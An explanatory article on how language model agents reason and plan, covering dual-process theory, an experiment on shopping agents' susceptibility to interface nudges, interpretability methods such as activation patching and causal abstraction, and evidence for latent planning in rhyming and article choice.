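# How Language Model and Multimodal Agents Reason and Plan: Explanations in Terms of Fast and Deliberate Processing

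## What do "fast" and "deliberate" mean for a language model agent?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to choose actions towards a goal. Ordinary code gives the model an input such as a web page or a camera image, carries out the action the model selects, and feeds back the result. Researchers who try to explain how such agents reason and plan often sort what they find into fast and deliberate processing, terms from the psychology of human thought.

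Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train from Leeds to London that arrives before noon on Friday. The agent can click the first button that looks plausible, or it can list the departures, keep the two that arrive in time, compare their prices, notice on the payment page that the date has changed to Saturday, and go back to search again. Clicking the first plausible button is fast processing, in which the agent produces an action automatically, without forming intermediate results that it keeps and reworks. When the agent makes a shortlist and returns to the search page, it is processing deliberately, because it forms and keeps intermediate results, then uses or revises them to reach its action.

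Both routes can end in a click on the same ticket, so the click alone is not enough to tell which route the agent took. Researchers have to look at how the agent came to click, and they use different evidence.

### A division from psychology

The psychologist Jonathan Evans finds versions of the idea of two kinds of thinking in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud. Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace its origins in theories of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. In one of the earliest papers, from 1975, Peter Wason and Evans proposed that one process produces a person's answer to a logic problem and a different process produces the person's explanation of it. In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave separate groups different solutions to the same problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they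 had received, and they were confident in those reasons.

Evans studied dual processes in reasoning for about 20 years before he treated them as a general feature of the mind. In an interview with Social Science Space (2024), he credited this change to Arthur Reber's book on implicit learning, which linked the division to evolution, and to the work of his co-author Keith Stanovich. By then, Stanovich and Richard West had introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized those labels. In it, System 1 works quickly and with little effort, while System 2 gives attention to demanding mental work such as a long multiplication. Many versions of the theory add that deliberate thought uses working memory, a small store that holds one result while a person works out the next.

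In a stock example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, which would make the total $1.20; the correct answer is five cents. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, often gave the ten-cent answer too. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, describe this similarity but call the parallel functional rather than mechanistic. They compare inputs and outputs, and don't claim that a model contains two cognitive systems. That caution seems right, because the human theory also makes claims about consciousness, effort and evolution that have no obvious counterpart in a neural network, and some psychologists doubt the two-way split even in people.

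### From a token to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes something and adds its result back in, and a mechanism called attention lets it bring in information from earlier positions. At the bottom of the stack the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. At the top, one multiplication by a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

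probabilities for the next token = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, norm rescales it, W is the fixed matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to this prediction. The surrounding program then picks a token, appends it to the input and starts another pass.

Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. A model can get more steps by writing out intermediate results, which become input to later passes. For example, if it writes "the 8:15 arrives at 10:30" before it names a train, every later pass can use that sentence. Intermediate reasoning written before the answer or action is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain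 of thought before it answers. Users can set how much reasoning current commercial models do, often from none to high.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of state and cycles through reasoning, acting and observing. A harness can run a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, in the same way. A web agent observes both the pixels on the screen and the underlying structure of the page. The network's weights do not change between steps, so anything the agent needs to remember must be in the text it receives or in a memory that the harness maintains. The full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions on one task is called a trajectory. The trajectory for the train booking might include dozens of pages and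 clicks, with many forward passes before each click.

Researchers draw the line between fast and deliberate processing in three places: between a forward pass and a written chain of thought, between automatic and reusable representations within one pass, and between separate modules of one agent.

### Between a forward pass and a written chain of thought

Under the most common definition, an answer is fast if the model gives it without a chain of thought and deliberate if it follows one. This is easy to apply because providers let users switch reasoning on or off. Halimeh and colleagues did this in an experiment close to the train case. They built a small online grocery shop with six categories of two products each and had 3,600 agents shop there, using six models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with reasoning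 on high. A third of all the agents saw a plain shop. Another third found one product in each category already selected, which psychologists regard as a cue to automatic processing. The rest saw a notice marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, a cue that a shopper has to read and weigh.

The researchers balanced the products so that an agent under no influence would pick the target product half the time, and agents did so in the plain shop. Agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. In contrast, they followed the customer-satisfaction notice slightly more often with reasoning, rising from about 96% with reasoning off to 98% with high reasoning. These effects varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is roughly chance. The increase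 in following the notice came mainly from the smaller models, since the flagship models already followed it so often that their rate could rise only a little.

So turning reasoning on does change behaviour, and in a direction that dual-process theory predicts. But the agents remained about as easy to steer, only by a different cue, so "deliberate" does not mean "correct". The experiment cannot show the computation behind either setting. Agents with reasoning off still moved through six product categories, reviewed a summary page and confirmed the purchase, which took many forward passes. The "no reasoning" setting removed the chain of thought but left the agent's loop in place.

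Some systems do decide in a single forward pass. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) describes one such family of open models, released in September 2026, that take a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) notes that others call these "System 1 models". Their arrival has confused the terminology. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reserves System 1 for models of this kind and calls ordinary language models "System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. By that definition, GPT-3's instant ten-cent answer came from a System 2 machine, although Halimeh and colleagues treat it as a textbook System 1 error.

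Roitman is tracking latency and cost, which matter to an engineer. By his figures, a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to make a decision that a specialised model makes in 10 to 70 milliseconds. But latency is a poor guide to whether a system formed an intermediate result and then used it, because a model can spend several seconds writing a polite paragraph that contains no intermediate result.

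### Between automatic and reusable representations inside one pass

Other researchers draw the distinction between fast and deliberate processing inside the network, where no switch separates the two. The fullest attempt is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, summarises for general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Anthropic starts from a comparison with the brain. People are unaware of the circuits that hold their posture, but they can describe, control and reason with a plan to go shopping. The study examines whether a language model has a similar small set of internal representations on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

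To find candidates, the researchers built a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average over a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention a concept from effects specific to one prompt. J-space is the set of internal representations that the lens finds, which are those the model is ready to put into words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five, while the lens detected "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers. Neither word was in the prompt or the output.

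When J-space was suppressed, the model still produced fluent text, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. This is the evidence that J-space is involved in deliberate processing. On this definition, a model can deliberate without writing anything, by forming an intermediate result that later layers use. Multi-step reasoning that is carried by activations and absent from the text is called silent reasoning. A single forward pass can therefore contain both fast and deliberate processing, although it counts as fast when the boundary is the chain of thought.

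The workspace's boundary is less sharp than the word "workspace" suggests. The basic form of the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The researchers regard it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure. They also do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, because the broadcasting they observe happens within one pass, while broadcasting in the brain depends on signals that loop back.

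### Between a fast module and a slow module

Engineers often put the division into the design of the agent instead. In *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*, Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024) at Google DeepMind split one agent into two. The Talker converses with the user. The Reasoner plans over several steps, calls tools such as a search engine, and maintains what the designers call a belief, a structured record of the user's goals, habits and obstacles. The two communicate mainly through memory. The Reasoner stores an updated belief after each round of work, and the Talker reads whichever belief is stored when it needs to reply, even if the Reasoner is still revising it. This keeps the conversation quick, but the Talker may be working from old information.

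Christakopoulou and colleagues tried this on a sleep coach. A slightly outdated belief does little harm while the coach is still getting to know the user. It causes problems when the user asks for a plan and the stored belief still places the conversation in its opening phase. In the published example, the Talker then produced a plan alone, with generic tips (including blackout curtains against noise) and none of the resources the Reasoner could have fetched. The researchers call this a snap judgement. To prevent it, they make the Talker wait for the Reasoner to finish once the belief records that the user has reached the planning phase. This rule cannot catch every case because it depends on the same belief that can be out of date.

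The evidence is a handful of exchanges with one sleep coach, with no measured comparison against a single agent, so it illustrates the design but does not establish that the split improves anything. It also shows that separate modules need not be different networks, since Talker and Reasoner both ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They differed in their instructions, the Reasoner's chain-of-thought prompts and tools, and the rule about which one waits for the other.

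More recent designs do use different networks. Bailo calls the fast-and-slow pairing a design template for agents, and it has also spread to robots. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model makes the bounded choices in an agent's workflow, such as picking from a list of options. A large model handles planning, open-ended writing and cases where the small model is uncertain.

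Bailo's own agent plays the video game Doom. A fast model picks a command every half second, and a gate hands control to a slower reasoning model when, for instance, the fast model has had low confidence three times in a row or the player has stopped making progress. No version of the agent reached the exit in 33 games, but versions that committed to the reasoning model's plans explored more of the map and opened more doors. Bailo also ran a control in which the same gate triggered a fixed command to explore, without any reasoning. That agent also covered more ground, although it died more often. At least part of the apparent benefit of deliberation in such an agent may therefore come from interrupting the fast model and sticking to something else for a while.

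The same choice can be fast by one of the three boundaries and deliberate by another. For example, a train-booking agent with reasoning switched off might click the 8:15 without writing a chain of thought, which makes the choice fast by the standard of written reasoning. But if the network represented "arrives before noon" in its middle layers and later layers used that to rule out the 9:45, the choice was deliberate by the standard of reusable representations. If the harness had assigned the click to a component named "planner", a module diagram would also classify it as deliberate. Anyone who calls an agent's choice deliberate therefore has to state which boundary they mean.

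### Reading the inside of the network

We can observe an agent's clicks and written text directly, but drawing the boundary between fast and deliberate processing inside a forward pass requires tools from mechanistic interpretability. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the workspace study, describes this field as the attempt to reverse-engineer how models carry out their computations. Its methods analyze activations, the numbers that the network computes during a pass.

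A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as a refundable fare. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from activations, such as whether the train the model is considering arrives before noon. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as a request for Friday and a request for Saturday. They then replace an activation in the Friday run with its counterpart from the Saturday run and see whether the output changes. If the agent now clicks on Saturday, the patched activation carried information that affected the choice of day. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen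 direction, such as towards checking the date before payment.

All of these methods select a few quantities from a great many, because a person could not use the full record as an explanation. If a network has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, it produces 655,360 of these numbers for each token, or about 33 billion for a booking that runs to 50,000 tokens. A customer could not learn why the agent bought a ticket for Saturday by reading them all. A useful answer has to keep only a few facts, such as which date the agent had stored, whether it checked that date against the request, and whether the check changed the click. "Fast" and "deliberate" are a proposal about what to keep, namely whether an intermediate result formed, whether it lasted, and whether a later step used it.

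## When does a simplified account of a model count as an explanation?

An account that reduces the booking agent's 33 billion numbers to three facts is easy to get wrong. Someone could write a plausible one without looking inside the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call such accounts "just-so" stories and ask when a simple algorithm is instead a faithful interpretation of a network. They answer with a theory that researchers have also applied to weather and brains, where many small variables have to be grouped into a few large ones. Neural networks are easier to study in that researchers can measure and overwrite every number in them exactly.

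### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. The low-level model is the network, in which every activation is a variable. The high-level model is a short algorithm with a few variables and a rule for computing each one. A mapping assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations and translates their values into values of that variable, leaving out the remaining activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a group of activations has the same effect, after translation, as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

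*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions to test a mapping between an algorithm's variables and a model's activations. Researchers run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, then use activation patching to copy the activations that stand for one variable from the source run into the base run. They make the same swap in the algorithm to predict the model's new output, and compare the prediction with the actual output.

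Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first adds a and b to get a subtotal S, then adds c. The base input is (2, 3, 4), so S is 5 and the output is 9. The source input is (5, 1, 7), so S is 6 and the output is 13. If the proposal is right, replacing the base run's S with the source run's leaves c at 4 and changes the output from 9 to 10.

The prediction of 10 is useful because neither input gives 10 by itself. A patch with no effect would leave the output at 9, and a patch that carried over the whole source calculation would give 13. If the activations held only a, the output would be 12. But this swap cannot rule out a network that adds b and c first. In that case the activations would hold 7 on the base input and 8 on the source input, and the swap would also give 10. With (5, 1, 9) as the source instead, the swap would still give 10 if the network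 adds a and b first, but 12 if it adds b and c first.

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

interchange intervention accuracy = matching outputs after a swap / swaps tried

If 180 of 200 swaps in the invented example give the predicted output, the accuracy is 180/200 = 0.90.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness, and researchers have to choose what score is high enough for their task. A score of 0.90 means less when the only possible answers are yes and no, because guessing would score about 0.50. It also matters which swaps fail. If all 20 failures in the example involved subtotals of 10 or more, the account would be good for small subtotals but unreliable for large ones, and the overall score of 0.90 would not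 show this.

Geiger and colleagues work through a case where the right answer is known in advance. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, using four neurons for each of the first two comparisons. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap, including more than half a million that combined two source inputs.

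A trained network comes with no such plan, and its variables are usually spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations into new coordinates. Researchers choose how many coordinates should hold the variable, and training adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that this recovers the two comparisons in a network trained on the shapes task. But the search optimises the mapping for the same kind of match that the test then measures, which leads to the main objection to the method.

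### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a network uses an intermediate result comes in four strengths, shown here for the subtotal S:

1. A probe can decode the information. It reads S from the activations.
2. Changing the information changes the output. Patching or deleting the activations that carry S alters the answer in some way.
3. The output changes as the account predicts. Swapping in an S of 6 gives 10.
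4. The account holds on new inputs. The swaps still work on inputs unlike those that the researchers used to find S.

A probe can succeed on the first rung for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. If a layer represents a and b separately, a linear probe can also get S exactly right by adding them itself, even if the network never computes a subtotal.

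*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Some researchers tested this assumption by intervening on the model's representations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Others repeatedly trained probes for properties such as parts of speech, removed what each probe had found from the representations, and concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses.

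*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that information can be decodable without affecting the answer, and can affect the answer without being easily decodable. It studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tokens for small regions, trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. So a representation can reach the second rung without the first. Patching alone also could not show whether a token carried the count or passed on some intermediate signal, which the third rung is meant to resolve.

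A probe can also rely on a mix of features that the model uses and features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) identified the features a probe relied on using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. The probe's weights alone did not show which features the model also used.

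### The non-linear representation dilemma

The third rung is much less demanding than it looks if researchers may use any mapping they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network there is a mapping that makes the two match perfectly.

Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. Every layer must keep enough information to distinguish each input from every other, and every possible output must be reachable from some setting of each layer's activations. A sufficiently complex mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to produce it. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only stores the input information and produces the output. The other three assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed,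 that the network has enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found such mappings even for networks that could not solve the task. They gave open language models from the Pythia family sentences in which one of two friends gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. A non-linear mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On the shapes task, the most complex mapping scored over 80% with a small random network.

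A linear mapping may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted mapping can find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow between these extremes.

One reply is to keep the mapping linear, and the experiments give this some support. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. But the researchers could not turn this into a formal argument for linearity, and the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have been learning part of the task too.

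Linearity is also an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. It did cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that clearly use non-linear representations. The assumption seems reasonable for language models, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence for it because most researchers search with linear tools.

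Even a linear mapping can find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine these directions so that swapping the subject's gender pushes the activations towards a plural verb, and the network appears to follow a rule that English doesn't have. The researchers trained such a mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and the swaps strongly shifted the model's verbs.

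The same study also found a parasite in an account that researchers had considered plausible. When people add 27 and 64 by hand, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, does the same, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Swaps made with a linear mapping reliably changed answers in this way. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions identified by the mapping, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence against an account in which those dimensions carry the one, but it does not prove that the model never used them, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

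Another reply is to test whether the mapping generalises. On the naming task, the non-linear mapping passed on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new. "New inputs" on the fourth rung therefore has to mean inputs that differ in some relevant way. This test can expose a mapping that has memorised its examples, but it may not catch a parasite, because a direction that separates men from women could also separate unfamiliar names. Deletion is a better check for parasites. In either case, running the search on a network with random weights is a useful control, because it shows how high the mapping can score when there is nothing to find.

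### What a claim of deliberation has to show

Anyone who says that a model deliberates is proposing a high-level model with at least one intermediate result, which the network forms, keeps, and uses or revises. In the train-booking example, that result might be a shortlist of trains that arrive in time. Suppose the base request is for the cheapest train that arrives before noon, and the source request is for the fastest that arrives before three. If the agent makes a shortlist first, replacing the base shortlist with the source shortlist should lead it to click the cheapest train that arrives before three. That click is as informative as the 10 in the adding example if neither request alone would have led to that train.

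The deliberate account also has to fit the evidence better than a fast account, in which the request and the page lead to the click without any shortlist. Sutter and colleagues point to earlier work showing that several mappings can fit the same network, so a high score for the deliberate account does not by itself rule out the fast one. Telling them apart requires swaps for which they predict different clicks. Anthropic's finding that suppressing J-space impairs complex reasoning is, taken alone, evidence on the second rung. It shows that those representations matter, but not which intermediate result they supply.

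It can be hard to establish whether a network ever computed an intermediate result. In the invented adder, one layer might hold a, b and c separately and the next might add all three at once. A rotation could still pick out the direction along which a + b varies. Swapping along that direction would change the stored 2 and 3 into 2.5 and 3.5, which add up to 6, and the output would become 10. Every swap would succeed, although the network never computed a subtotal as a separate step. Researchers can guard against this by trying the same swap on the raw input. If it works equally well there, its success in a later layer is no evidence that the layer formed the result. A shortlist is a better test case than a sum, because a linear mapping usually could not work one out from a request and a timetable.

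To show that the network keeps a result, researchers need to find it again at a later layer, token or forward pass, and show that swapping it there has the predicted effect. To show that the network revises a result, they also need to specify what would make it do so, and show that supplying that cause changes both the result and the action. Tests of latent planning apply these standards to a representation of a later output inside a single forward pass. The standards are harder to apply to an agent because each action changes what the agent observes next, so researchers can no longer swap one value while holding everything else fixed.

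## Does a model plan ahead within a single forward pass?

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning because a writer who has chosen the last word of a line has to lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

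The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, "habit" became the likely ending, and the model changed the words leading up to it to fit. They could also inject a word unrelated to the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they switched on a "green" feature at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

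This is latent planning, in which the model holds an internal representation of a later output that both causes that output and shapes what comes before it. The plan forms in the forward pass that processes the newline. The later passes that generate the line retrieve the plan through attention, so it persists without appearing in the text.

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies, both from 2024, of planning in networks that play games. One found learned look-ahead in chess-playing networks, and the other was on planning in block-moving games such as Sokoban. Look-ahead is obviously useful in a game, because the value of a move depends on what follows it. It is less obvious why a language model would look ahead, since its basic training scores it on one next token at a time.

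### How a transcoder circuit reveals a plan

Alongside attention, each layer of the network has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at one position. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce the MLP's output from many more units, only a few of which are active at once:

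z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The function f helps keep most entries at zero. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

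To analyse a prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, fix the attention patterns at the values the model produced, and add an error term for what the transcoder doesn't reproduce. They can then calculate how much each feature directly contributes to each later one. For example, if a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and adds 0.5 per unit to the input of a later feature, the link between them has a weight of 2. They work backwards from an output token, discard the weak links and group features with similar labels. They call the result a feature circuit or an attribution graph.

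In the circuit for "rabbit", features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline. The "rabbit" features then promote the final word. In a second circuit, traced back from the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead up to a phrase such as "like a starving rabbit".

This kind of circuit describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in that model. When they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Injecting "green" into the carrot couplet had an effect only at the newline. These results meet the third rung of the ladder of evidence, which requires the output to change as the account predicts, and the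 random sample partly meets the fourth.

These results don't show how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. Across all their work, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

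### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the couplet result to define latent planning, which requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

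In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the word "is" would follow whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably did nothing to produce it. The injected poems also show the difference. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads up to its last word, whereas "who tried to be helpful and green" ends on the same word with almost no preparation.

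Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". Choosing correctly between "a" and "an" requires some information about the noun that will follow. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate features that promote "an". The model writes "an", then writes "accountant" in the next forward pass. The noun's representation therefore forms and affects the choice of article within a single pass.

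The researchers tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only 105 of these needed "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. To avoid rewarding that habit, they report recall for each article separately:

recall of "an" = examples where the model correctly wrote "an" / examples that need "an"

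Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every model size, but recall of "an" was zero in the two smallest models, which always wrote "a". Recall of "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and exceeded 0.8 at 14 billion. Results on a similar task suggest that difficulty working out the answer was not the only reason the small models failed. When they were told that there were five dogs and that four of them left, they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

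To test whether the planning features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on examples that a model had got right. This reduced the probability of the correct article, but only when the answer was "an". They also multiplied the features by five on examples that a model had got wrong, which greatly improved performance on "an" and had almost no effect on "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a plan mainly to override it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the planning features also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had far fewer of these features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. So these models seem to have the mechanism but fail to activate it reliably.

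The researchers also tested whether the planning features work without a chain of other features, as they could if the vector for "accountant" happened to point towards "an" in the final scoring step. They froze all the other features, so that the planning features could act only directly. Deleting the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so much of their effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

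Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. I would still give the result limited weight, because the plan reaches only one word beyond the next one.

The method also worked poorly in Spanish, where models had to choose between "el" and "la". Recall of "la" never rose above 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them.

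### Rhyme in open models

To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets and had them write the second. The largest of the five models produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits looked more like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku. The model wrote most of the second line with little planning. Then features that signal that a line is about to end made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

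The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered second lines and had the steered model finish each. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when finishing that line, but it did about equally well with either.

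A few circuits did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the 14-billion-parameter model on simple stories, only about 10% of its outputs contained that word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steer with the difference between two averages:

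steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activation for lines ending in "-ight" − mean activation for lines ending in "-ing")

They add this vector at a single token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word, leaving "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and had the model supply an ending. If the model produces the planned rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words were leading towards it. All 23 models passed. Lines steered towards a new rhyme also led to it about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Steering the model towards a different answer to a question also changed its choice between "a" and "an", consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's result.

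The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, so the steering itself may have produced the rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, and the steering with it, so their test can detect weaker preparation. But one or two words near the end of a line, such as "golden" before "light", can be enough to pass it. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads (units of a layer's attention mechanism) accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually contributed towards the end of the line. Together, the studies support short-range preparation for a rhyme in open models, but they provide much less evidence that the rhyme shapes the whole line.

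### Where the rhyme information sits

In Haiku, the planned words appeared at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer every open model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched activations from one line into the run on the other and counted how often the completion rhymed with the substituted word. These are the rates when they patched every layer at one position:

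| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The information moved from the last word to the newline only in Gemma 3 27B. Patching a single layer at the last word stopped working at around layer 30, while patching at the newline began to work and peaked at layer 33, where it produced the substituted rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline produced the substituted rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. However, the newline is not the only route. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B could still plan its rhyme when they blocked attention to either the newline or the last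 word, but not when they blocked both.

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval around their 63% result is 48% to 78%. They also supplied the opening words of the second line and scored only its rhyme, so their patching tests forward planning alone.

The results at the last word are weak evidence of a plan for another reason. Some of the successful patches were in the first few layers, where the activation mostly encodes the word itself. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in those layers is close to editing the prompt, and any model that rhymes should respond to that. The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect from patching it is better evidence that the network has formed a new representation.

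The reported difference between Haiku and most open models may come partly from the methods and tools used to study them. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. Haiku may therefore rely on both positions too. With their transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues found features for whole words. Hanna and Ameisen mostly found separate features for vowels and consonants, and they say their search missed many features.

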